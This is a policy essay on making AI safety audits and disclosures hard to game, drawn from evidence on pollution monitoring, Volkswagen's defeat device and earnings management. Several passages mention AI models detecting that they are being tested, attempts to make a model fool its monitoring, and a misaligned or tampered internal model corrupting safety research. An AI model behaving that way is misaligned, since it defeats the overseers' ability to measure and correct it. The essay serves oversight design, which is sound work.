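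The biggest gap is that nobody checks the auditor's work. The attorney general can seek a fine from a developer that fails to get an audit, but the Act sets no penalty for an auditor that does a bad one. Other laws might allow a suit for fraud or negligence. In Gujarat, auditors could already lose their certification for false reports, but they still falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit when nobody was repeating their measurements.

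Illinois could move closer to the Gujarat design by building on the Act, which already charges large developers a proportional share of the state's administrative costs. The legislature could fund auditors' fees in the same way and have the state agency assign the auditors. Random assignment would have less effect than it did in Gujarat because there are only a few competent firms, but a developer could no longer dismiss an auditor over an unfavorable report.

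### The auditors promised to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration in September 2026. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On December 3, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post).

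This could put outside auditors inside the companies a year before Illinois requires them. But the companies have promised only to hire auditors, and no deadline applies to the audit itself, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They also have until January 31, 2027, to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so they may choose their auditors a month before deciding what those auditors could hold them to. They will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. Such a committee could also hire the auditor, as in finance, but the companies have not publicly committed to this.

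Illinois lets developers follow federal rules instead of its own only if those rules require an independent audit at least substantially equivalent to the one Illinois requires. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so the accord probably could not replace the Illinois audit.

A proposal in Congress comes closer to the PCAOB model. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. Under the federal draft, developers would still choose and hire their auditors, so it would strengthen oversight of auditors without changing who pays them. The evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that this would help, but not that it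 would improve audits as much as the changes in Gujarat did.

### Following the plan and having a good plan

In the earlier example, a developer tested its model without tools and reported 11 practice break-ins out of 40, below its threshold of 20. An auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test, recorded 11 and followed its framework. But a compliance audit doesn't assess whether 20 is a sensible threshold or whether a test without tools can measure the danger, so a developer with a poor plan can pass an honest audit every year.

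The auditors in Gujarat did not face this problem, because the government set the pollution limits and they only had to measure accurately. Company auditors also apply accounting rules that the client did not write. Under the American state laws, however, the developer writes most of the standard itself.

The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance. The bill limits it to section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks and safety reports, so it does not cover incident reporting, which is in another section. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. The required contents do not include a judgment on whether the thresholds or safeguards are adequate.

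An ambitious auditor could still do somewhat more than tick boxes. Section 10 includes the ban on misleading statements, so the auditor could reasonably ask whether the reported score of 11 misleads readers. The Act does not define "internal controls", as DLA Piper notes, so an auditor assessing them could also ask who chose the test set-up and whether anyone had the authority to delay the release. But a developer that dislikes such questions can look for an auditor who reads the Act more narrowly.

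Audits that check whether developers follow their plans, but not whether those plans are adequate, may even encourage more thin plans like Anthropic's compliance framework, because auditors make broken promises more likely to be caught.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in 2026 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines auditing as both verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest level involves a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest calls for continuous verification that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the higher levels need further technical work before anyone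 can use them.

A scale like this would make the label "independently audited" much more informative. Without it, an auditor who spends two weeks reading documents that the developer selected could issue a certificate that looks similar to one from an auditor who chooses the tests and runs them on the actual model. But the level describes how thorough the audit was, and readers would still need to know who hired the auditor, because a client that can choose among auditors may find one who interprets "deception-resilient" generously.

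Backchecks could test whether auditors deserve the level they claim. In one respect they should be easier in AI than in Gujarat, where pollution could change in the days between the two readings. A developer can keep an exact copy of the model for a second team to test months later. That team must be free to choose its own tools, prompts and number of attempts, because repeating a weak test exactly would only reproduce the misleading score.

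An auditor's judgment of whether a plan is adequate is harder to backcheck, because two competent experts can disagree about whether 20 break-ins is too many. This room for disagreement also makes a favourable opinion easier to buy. It is probably safer for a public body to set minimum standards for thresholds and tests, and for auditors to report separately on whether the developer followed its plan and whether the plan meets those standards. If an auditor gives only one verdict, customers may think a pass means the model is safe when it means only that the developer followed its own plan.

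## Does it matter when and how the measurement is taken?

An honest, well-paid auditor can still report a misleading number if the firm knows when the test will happen and what it will cover, because the firm then only has to behave well during the test. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in air pollution, where satellites and roadside sensors keep measuring while the official instrument is off.

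### Monitors that run one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a national network of monitors to decide whether counties meet its limits on particulates. At many sites, a technician must collect a filter by hand and send it to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in the 1990s that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day. To save money, the agency let many sites run every third or sixth day, and it published the dates for the whole country before each year began. A county that fails the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for highways, so local officials care a good deal about what the monitors record on those dates.

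Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared the air on monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013, using a NASA satellite that recorded haze over squares 10 kilometres wide at about 10:30 each morning, whether or not the monitor below was running. Around sites monitored once every six days, particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days and roughly flat across the other five. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the drop is hard to explain unless someone was responding to the monitoring schedule.

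A gap of 1.6% is small, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. But it was more than 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and almost disappeared after a period of clean air.

The most convincing check uses 490 sites where the authorities retired a monitor that ran every sixth day. Because the monitoring calendar was national, Zou knew which days each retired monitor would have run. The gap between monitored and unmonitored days was about 2.1% while the monitors operated, and it closed at the same sites after they were retired. Pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored and barely changed on the others, which suggests that people had been briefly reducing pollution for the test, not moving it to another day. Zou also found no gap near monitors that ran every day, or near more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the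 same calendar but measured toxic pollutants with no legal limit to enforce.

It is less clear who was responsible. Factories seldom see last month's readings and would struggle to coordinate, so Zou suspects that local governments played a part. When these governments expect bad air, they issue public warnings that ask people to drive less, and they were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

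EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) estimates, from a similar analysis of 2014 to 2020 data, that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher near every-third-day monitors when they were off. Zou had found no significant gap at every-third-day sites, and the Inspector General's results for six-day sites were inconclusive, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the period and the method. The Inspector General's staff also looked at 423 intermittent sites individually and found that 151 had worse air on average when the monitor was off. They cautioned that this did not show malicious behaviour at any specific site. The EPA's air office replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it didn't share those analyses.

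The air office agreed to stop publishing the calendar and limited its release in December 2024. This will probably help less than hoped. State and local agencies still receive the dates because they run the monitors, and Zou's evidence points to them. A factory manager who learns a few dates can also work out the rest if the cycle stays regular.

### Missing readings

Air monitors that are supposed to run every day can still miss the most polluted days. The EPA typically accepts data from a monitor that delivers at least 75% of its scheduled readings in a quarter. The agency then ignores the missing days, in effect assuming that the air on those days was like the air on the others.

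Suppose a monitor is meant to take one reading a day for 100 days, and the limit is an average of 12 micrograms per cubic metre. The true level is 10 on 80 days and 35 on the other 20, so the true average is 15. If the monitor is off for 15 of the 20 dirty days, the remaining 85 readings average about 11.5, and the site passes even though every reading is accurate.

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for agencies that were taking advantage of this tolerance. Local agencies issue alerts when they forecast bad air quality, so the researchers checked whether monitors stopped recording around the alerts. Of the 1,359 monitors they tested, 11.7% showed a statistically significant change in the share of missing data, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The excess consisted of monitors that recorded less around alerts. These monitors were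 more common in counties that were already violating the limits, and they clustered in certain cities. In the Phoenix area, 23 of 86 monitors stood out.

One monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City stopped for 13 days in September 2013, just when officials closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge and caused huge traffic jams. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. Mu and colleagues did not establish why it stopped, but they found that over seven years the monitor was about a third less likely to record data on days with a pollution alert.

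EPA officials suggested to the researchers a more charitable explanation, that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance so they would be ready for the coming pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that, if so, the maintenance made the monitors miss the peak. Their reply shows that the data are biased, but not that the bias was intentional.

A better rule for missing data would help whatever the reason for the gaps. Under the EPA's Acid Rain Program, power plants measure their sulphur dioxide continuously. If a plant records fewer than 90% of its hours, the EPA fills in each missing hour with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. In the example above, filling the 15 missing days with the highest recorded value, 35, brings the average back to 15, so switching the monitor off gains nothing. Mu and colleagues note that experts credit this approach with the programme's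 near-perfect compliance. The rule is harsh on a plant whose monitor really does break down, but it also gives the plant a good reason to repair the monitor quickly.

### Automatic monitors in China

China's government judged city leaders partly on air quality, but until about 2013 the cities' own environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the capital without any outside check. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number. The government then connected the stations to a network that sent hourly readings straight to the central authorities and the public.

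Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Recorded levels of PM10, the coarser kind of particulate, jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation. The air had not changed, as neither satellite readings nor instruments at American consulates showed a jump. New instruments were not the cause, because the cities had kept the same equipment and method for measuring PM10. The new system required at least 20 hours of readings for a daily figure instead of 12, but the researchers found that this could not explain the jump either.

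The jump varied widely between cities. Of 74 cities with good enough data to study separately, 33 showed a clear increase, and in 12 the increase was more than 75 micrograms. Cities with dirtier air and lower incomes tended to have hidden more pollution.

Automation made it hard to alter a reading after the instrument had taken it, so some officials interfered with the instrument instead. They sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms that it chose and paid. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that many cities responded by giving other business to the firm that ran their monitors. The chance that a city had awarded its assigned firm a contract was 12.5% before the change and rose by 16.6 percentage points afterwards. After a city signed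 such a contract, pollution recorded on the ground fell but satellite readings did not. The researchers estimate that the collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in these cities.

Yang's (2026) conference response to *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, which has the same title as the paper, gives good reasons for caution. A city may hire the firm that already runs its national stations for convenience. If polluters moved a few kilometres away from a station, the monitor would record a real improvement that satellite data in 10-kilometre squares could miss. Yang also argues that the reform made cheating more expensive, since a city that once altered readings for free now had to pay for contracts. But collusion does happen. In 2018, police in the city of Linfen detained 16 people, including staff of the outside operator, for blocking inlets and spraying sensors, which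 had lowered readings by 30% to 50%.

Constant measurement can also help a polluter that sees the results first. The EPA's Inspector General reports that Texas gave one company near-real-time readings every five minutes from a nearby monitor. The company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions whenever the readings rose. Oklahoma had given the same company similar access but withdrew it after receiving an allegation like this.

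### Volkswagen and the fixed laboratory test

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show that the car met emission limits in a laboratory test with a set procedure. Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test and turned the full emission controls on, then weakened them in normal driving. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA's notice of violation, which Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes. The laboratory figures were accurate, but on the road the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, which counts about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States.

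A more careful laboratory using the same procedure would have got the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University got odd results when they measured emissions from a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW on the road for a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). Those results led the EPA and California's air regulator to investigate. In September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted using the software (CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*).

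Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass a road test with portable measuring equipment as well as a laboratory test. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers 117 cars that the centre's staff drove on the road. Most of the older diesels exceeded their laboratory limits, and some emitted several grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, against a limit of 0.18 or 0.08 grams. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the road limit.

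That perfect score needs two qualifications. The road limit was initially 2.1 times the laboratory limit, to allow for errors in the portable equipment, and the EU has since reduced the multiple to 1.1. The Joint Research Centre also drove the cars only within the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that the rules specify, so its results don't show how the cars behave outside those conditions. Roadside sensors help because they measure whatever cars pass. TU Dresden (2025) used sensor readings from 2013 to 2023 and found that the road test had finally brought diesel cars into compliance. The scandal itself and the tougher market checks that followed may also have contributed.

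The new test did not reduce emissions from cars already sold. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) estimates that 16 million vehicles in Europe and the United Kingdom still have emissions high enough to suggest illegal software, though high emissions alone don't prove it.

### Random or targeted checks

An experiment in Gujarat, separate from the one on auditors, suggests that random checks are not the right response to these cases. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants, and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The plants' compliance improved only slightly.

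When the regulator's own inspectors chose which plants to visit, they found more extreme violators than the random visits did. They visited half the plants less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. Finding extreme violators mattered because the regulator seldom imposed severe penalties on any other plants. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. The factor of three comes from a simulation, but the weak effect of the extra visits was observed in the experiment itself.

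The experiment was about which plants to visit, whereas the problem with the American monitors was when measurements were taken. A regulator can use its judgment to choose which firms to inspect without telling them when inspectors will come. But targeting requires inspectors who know something about the firms and have not been bribed. Fisman and colleagues found that after Chinese cities signed contracts with their monitors' operators, officials took less action against polluters near the monitors.

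A few random checks are still worthwhile. They show how common violations are among firms that nobody suspects, and they stop a firm from feeling safe just because it has learned what attracts an inspector's attention.

### Tests tied to a release date

The American state laws tie the safety report to a model's release, a date the developer chooses and knows months ahead. The developer can assign extra staff to watch the model's behaviour during the week of testing and then move them to other work, much as local officials could ask people to drive less on a monitored day.

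The value of a surprise inspection depends on what the inspector wants to measure. Suppose a developer cuts back its human review of AI agents for 30 days in every 90. An inspector who announces a visit will find full review. One unannounced visit on a random day has a one-in-three chance of catching the lapse, and three independent visits have about a 70% chance. Surprise helps much less when testing whether a model can design a virus, because a finished model's abilities don't change from day to day. For that test, it matters more whether the developer knows the questions in advance.

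Developers know the questions in many public tests, just as Volkswagen knew the driving procedure. If a model refuses 98% of the dangerous requests in a public set but only 80% of new ones of the same kind, the first figure mostly measures how well the developer has prepared the model for that set. This can happen by accident, because published questions easily end up in training data. An outside body can guard against this by keeping its questions secret. But testing a model on the developer's computers may reveal the questions to the developer, so the body would need a guarantee that the developer won't keep them, or a steady supply of new ones. Other experts would also find it hard to criticize secret questions, though publishing each set after its last use would partly solve that.

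Even when a company has no notice of a test, its model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Regulators therefore also need records of how models behave in ordinary use, for the same reason that Europe added a road test to its laboratory test for car emissions.

Missing results are easier to deal with. OpenAI disclosed that it had left six challenges out of a hacking test, so readers could work out the worst case. A rule modelled on the Acid Rain Program would make the worst case the official figure by counting every missing result as a challenge the model had completed. For a test of safeguards, it would count each missing attack as successful. This would be less harsh for developers than for power plants, because a developer whose software crashed can usually rerun the test, while a plant can't go back and measure its past emissions.

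### Models in use before release

A report tied to release also leaves out the months when only the company uses the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use their most capable models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next generation. A model with bad aims, or one an attacker had tampered with, could corrupt safety research or its successor's training long before a release report was due. One of the models in the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased.

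California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk should cover these months, and the European Code requires developers to describe how they use a model to build or test others. Charnock and colleagues note that neither set of rules specifies what information about internal deployment a company should disclose. They propose questions in four areas:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal model relates to the public ones, where it is far ahead of them, and how it scores on a few tests of AI research ability.
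- **Usage:** what work it does, whether it runs without human steering for seconds or for days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** what monitoring is in place, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool it.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company forbids, and what it will do if the model behaves worryingly.

Several of these answers could come from records that cover every working day. If a company reports that experts reviewed 60% of all changes to its training process in a quarter, it can't improve the figure much by being careful for a week.

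Companies have reasonable objections to disclosing details of internal use. These could reveal a research strategy to competitors, or help an attacker or a misaligned model get around the safeguards. News that a company had moved a lot of computing power to internal work might also push its rivals to hurry. Charnock and colleagues would publish only summaries and send the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outsiders. They concede that a regulator may still dislike what it reads, but giving regulators the chance to object is surely part of the purpose of disclosure.

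One proposal would have developers report test scores after every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. This removes some of the freedom to choose a date. However, the proposed figure for the share of computing power that goes to internal models is an average over the month before publication, so a company that publishes every three months would leave the other two months unreported. A company could also retire a powerful model on June 20 and truthfully leave it off a list of the models in use on June 30. A safer rule would require companies to report every model they used during the quarter and the highest score each one reached.

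| Measure | What it makes harder | Main weakness | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests | Tightening supervision only for the test | Little use for abilities that don't change from day to day | US monitors on a published schedule |
| Held-out questions | Preparing a model for particular questions | Questions leak, and few people can judge their quality | Volkswagen's laboratory and road results |
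| Continuing reports | Limiting good behaviour to test days and leaving out bad ones | Someone can tamper with the data at the source | China's automatic monitors |
| Disclosure about internal use | Keeping a powerful model out of sight until release | The company writes it, and outsiders have little to compare it with | No close parallel |

Targeted inspection would suit AI well because there are few large developers and a regulator could get to know each one. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. A random sample of the company's records would probably not have revealed them.

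Random checks would be more useful for the quarterly summaries. A company that writes its own summary and knows nobody will see the underlying records is in much the same position as a Chinese environmental bureau before automation. If an official could ask without warning for the complete logs of one randomly chosen week, inventing or trimming a summary would be much riskier, and the official would not have to run any tests.

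## Do precise thresholds and standard formats prevent gaming or invite it?

A developer that promises stronger safeguards once a model gives novices "meaningful" help with a biological weapon can decide what "meaningful" means after seeing the test results. If it sets the threshold at a score of 50% on a particular test instead, outsiders can check whether it kept its promise, but the developer knows that a score of 49% won't trigger the safeguards. Anyone who sets a limit or designs a reporting form faces a version of this problem. Accounting researchers have studied it for almost thirty years and still disagree about some of the findings.

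### Profits just above zero

A company about to report a $100,000 loss has a good reason to report a small profit instead, because lenders, suppliers and employees tend to offer better terms to a profitable company, even a barely profitable one. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that companies reported unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. Ordinary business activity should not make small losses much rarer than small profits, so they concluded that companies were managing their earnings.

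The usual method is to divide each company's profit by its size, sort the results into narrow intervals, and compare the count in each interval with the average of the counts on either side. Suppose 100 companies report moderate losses, 80 report small losses and 160 report small profits. The average of 100 and 160 is 130, so about 50 small losses seem to be missing. But the 160 probably includes companies that reported small losses as small profits, which makes 130 too high. *Kinked accounting?* (Chardonnens and Wallmeier, 2024) uses a different measure partly for this reason.

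Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued in 2005 and 2009 that researchers had created the gap themselves by dividing profits by share price and leaving some companies out of their samples. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that Durtschi and Easton had shown only that other methods make the gap disappear. If the intervals are the same width for every company, the smallest companies dominate the counts near zero. When Burgstahler and Chuk matched the width to company size, they also found the gap in profits that hadn't been divided by share price, except among the smallest quarter of companies, where the evidence was inconclusive. They also cite studies of closely related profit figures that managers have little reason to manipulate. Those figures show no gap after the same calculations, which is hard to explain if the calculations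 cause it.

Even if managers cause the gap, it doesn't show which companies took part or how. A company can reach a small profit by adjusting its accounting or by cutting its research budget, and the published profit looks the same either way.

The gap later vanished in the United States. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, date this to soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Chardonnens and Wallmeier find a more gradual decline, and some earlier work puts its start in the 1990s, before the Act. In Europe, the gap stayed about the same from 1988 to 2019, despite new audit rules in 2006 and 2014 that resembled parts of the American law. The European rules put less weight on testing financial controls and on executives' personal responsibility. That might explain the difference, but so might culture or the mix of companies.

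The absence of a gap also doesn't prove honesty. *Earnings management in the aftermath of the zero-earnings discontinuity disappearance*, which covers American companies from 2002 to 2011, reports that companies with small profits and companies with small losses were still pushing their earnings upward. If all companies near zero inflate their earnings by a similar amount and some still fall short, the counts on either side can look normal.

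An AI regulator would have even less chance of spotting manipulation this way. The studies of company profits use tens of thousands of reports, while the largest AI developers together release perhaps a few dozen models a year.

### Companies that stay small

A threshold can also determine who has to follow a rule. The Sarbanes-Oxley requirement for an auditor's opinion on financial controls applies only to companies whose shares held by outsiders are worth at least $75 million. Smaller companies received several postponements before getting a permanent exemption in 2010.

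Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared exempt companies below the threshold with somewhat larger ones that had to comply, before and after the Act. The exempt companies began to invest less, pay out more cash and leave fewer shares in outsiders' hands. Their exemption depended on the value of those shares on one day a year, the last trading day of the second financial quarter. In that quarter they disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings, which both tend to lower the share price. These effects were weaker for companies further from the threshold.

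The rule for leaving the regulated group probably gave companies more reason to stay below the threshold. Until the end of 2005, a company that had crossed $75 million could leave only if both its revenue and its outside shareholdings stayed below $25 million for two years in a row, so one good quarter could lead to years of extra audits. According to Gao and colleagues, Peter Iliev found in an early version of his 2010 study that audit fees doubled for small companies in their first year of compliance and that their shareholders lost money.

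Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, measured how common this was using figures from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015. There was no detectable bunching just below the limit before the Act. Afterwards there were 151 more reports there than the 1,121 expected, an excess of about 13%, and nearly all of it came before 2010. Dharmapala takes the limited bunching as a sign that the audits were less of a burden than companies complained, but adds that managing the value of one's shares may be expensive. Dharmapala also cites a later study by Gao, in which companies facing high audit costs found a cheaper way to stay below the limit. They counted more of their shares as belonging to insiders, so that fewer counted towards it.

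### The legal limit on computation

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can control this figure far more easily than a company can control its share price, because it plans a training run months ahead and can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵. The leading companies would have little reason to do this, because they compete on how capable their models are, and publishing a safety framework costs very little compared with a large training run. A smaller company whose next model would only just exceed the limit might choose to stay below it, much like the companies at $74 million.

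I would expect more trouble from what the figure leaves out, as with the insiders' shares.

California's law counts computation used for later fine-tuning but does not mention computation used to generate training data with another model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ to generate training data for that model with an older one. The total is above the limit, but the developer could argue that only the first figure counts. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes computation used to generate synthetic data in the total.

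The revenue test creates a different loophole. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing can use far more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and still avoid the heaviest duties, because its revenue is below $500 million.

The limit will also become outdated as better training methods produce the same ability with less computation. California's law addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions.

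Still, a computing threshold is a good way to decide who must report. A developer's own records are enough to determine whether it has crossed the threshold, whereas employers could escape New York City's hiring law by describing their software differently. The amount of computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is, but the state laws don't use it for that.

### Numbers that a developer sets for itself

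METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies and finds that most avoid relying heavily on numerical test scores. The exceptions are xAI and Magic, a small coding company. The best-known threshold is the 50% limit on lying in xAI's August 2025 framework.

This 50% limit is less precise than it looks. The same framework says xAI "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, and METR does not list xAI among the seven companies that say they intend to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing. How often a model lies depends on how hard the testers press it to lie. A company that can choose the pressure has considerable influence over the score, so the limit means little until somebody also specifies the test method.

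A fixed test also loses value over time. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a simple model in which a test score is

**s = q + ξ + ε/B**

Here q is the quality the test should measure, ξ is any steady distortion (for instance, from the developer training the model on similar questions), ε is random error, and B is the test's validity, so the error grows as validity falls. A question adds most to B when it is about as hard as current models can manage and has not leaked. If a test has 100 questions, 60 of them are now too easy and half of the rest have leaked, only 20 are still much use for comparing two leading models.

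Exposure to test questions during training can help or hurt the developer, depending on the test. On a test of dangerous knowledge, leaked questions raise the score and push the model towards the threshold, so the developer has a strong reason to point out the leak. On an honesty test, training on similar questions makes the model look safer, so the developer has much less reason to mention it.

Esposito and Zhang would publish the procedures and have an independent body keep renewing a secret set of questions. That complicates a numerical limit, because 50% on this year's questions may be easier or harder to reach than 50% on last year's. The body would have to test several models on both sets and adjust the limit for any difference in difficulty.

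### Vague duties and boilerplate

Since 2005, American listed companies have had to describe their main risks in their annual reports, a vague duty that many have met with boilerplate, warning of competition, recessions and natural disasters in words that would fit any company. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how specific these sections were by counting details such as names, dates and amounts. Share prices responded more to specific reports, and analysts were better at judging the risks of the companies that wrote them.

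Boilerplate can be useful by accident, because when a company repeats the same text every year, a change probably means that something has happened. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared American companies' regular reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier reports. Companies that changed their wording a lot went on to have lower profits and more bankruptcies than those that changed it little. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone, possibly because shareholders are more likely to sue a company for omitting bad news than for omitting good news.

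Investors seem to have missed most of this. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, and fell only months later, when the bad news came out in other ways. An investor who bought shares in the companies with stable wording and bet against the others would have earned up to about 7% a year more than standard models predict. When companies were sorted only by changes in the risk section, the figure was over 22%. Gains that large in old data often shrink once traders know about them, so they are better evidence that readers overlooked the changes than of how much the changes were worth.

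*Lazy Prices* gives the example of Baxter, a medical products company that had set money aside for problems with its Colleague infusion pumps. In its report for 2008, Baxter said additional charges were possible. A year later it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", and mentioned the pumps almost three times as often. The share price hardly reacted. About two months later, news broke of stricter regulation and a recall of the pumps, and the shares fell by more than 20% in two weeks.

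Cohen and colleagues' explanation is that readers can see at once what has changed in financial tables, which print last year's figures beside this year's, but not in the text, which is printed without last year's wording. Annual reports had also grown to about six times their 1995 length.

AI safety documents have the same weakness. When Anthropic stopped mentioning that one set of biology questions had become too easy for the results to rule out danger, only a reader who remembered the previous report would have noticed. The state laws require large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but not to compare each model's safety report with the last. Producing a version with the changes marked would take almost no effort. Marked changes would be less useful if developers rewrote every paragraph each time, so the rule should require both the marked version and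 a short list of the tests, thresholds and warnings added, altered or dropped.

The thresholds are still mostly verbal. In the frameworks that METR reviewed, for example, Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Microsoft reasonably argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science is young. A verbal threshold can also include a fixed baseline. OpenAI's biology threshold is whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. People can disagree about what counts as "meaningful", but the date keeps the baseline from shifting as models improve. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended largely on one loose phrase elsewhere in OpenAI's framework.

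Counting keywords would not catch boilerplate in AI reports. Chae and colleagues examined the documentation of 500 popular open-weight models and found at least one keyword about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256 of them, but a keyword may come from a careful test or from a general disclaimer.

### Freedom to choose what counts

A specific, accurate report can still mislead if the company chooses what it covers. In the 1990s, the US Department of Energy opened a voluntary register of greenhouse gas emissions. A company could report on its entire business or just on selected projects. An electricity company could report a project that saved 200,000 tons of carbon dioxide in a year when its total emissions rose by 500,000 tons.

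That seems to be roughly what happened. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure* (2011), a study of electric utilities by Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon, found that participants in the register, taken together, reported reductions while their actual emissions rose. Emissions from utilities that stayed out fell. Joining had no significant effect on a company's carbon emissions per unit of electricity. Kim and Lyon could show this only because they had figures for the utilities' total emissions from another source, and no outsider has equivalent figures for the risks of an AI model.

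AI developers have similar freedom to choose which dangers their frameworks cover. The table shows the main risk areas in six of the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025.

| Developer | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Misalignment or loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
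| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

A company may leave an area blank without being evasive, because it judged the risk remote or deals with it in another document, and several of these companies have since revised their frameworks. But a reader who sees a developer pass every test in its own framework should know how many areas the framework covers. The European Code fixes part of the scope by requiring every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Of the six frameworks in the table, only Google DeepMind's covered all four.

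Disclosure rules should specify which models they cover as well as which risks. Google and OpenAI have both made promises that depend on their own judgment of which updates are important enough to cover. A rule could instead cover every version that customers can use, and allow a short report where the developer can show that little has changed.

### What a standard format can do

Standard formats make omissions easier to see. American regulators required companies to attach machine-readable labels to the numbers in their financial reports. In *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (2019), Elizabeth Blankespoor found that companies that had to label the details in their footnotes began to publish more numbers in them than similar companies that did not yet have to. The rule changed only how companies presented the information, not what they had to disclose.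 A likely reason is that companies expected more people to read the footnotes, and notice what was missing, once software could collect them.

Illinois will require large AI developers to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form. This will help only if every developer uses the same label for the same measurement. For example, o3 scored 44% on the harder format of the virology test. If another model scored 44% on the easier format, a database that listed both scores under one label would make two quite different results look equal.

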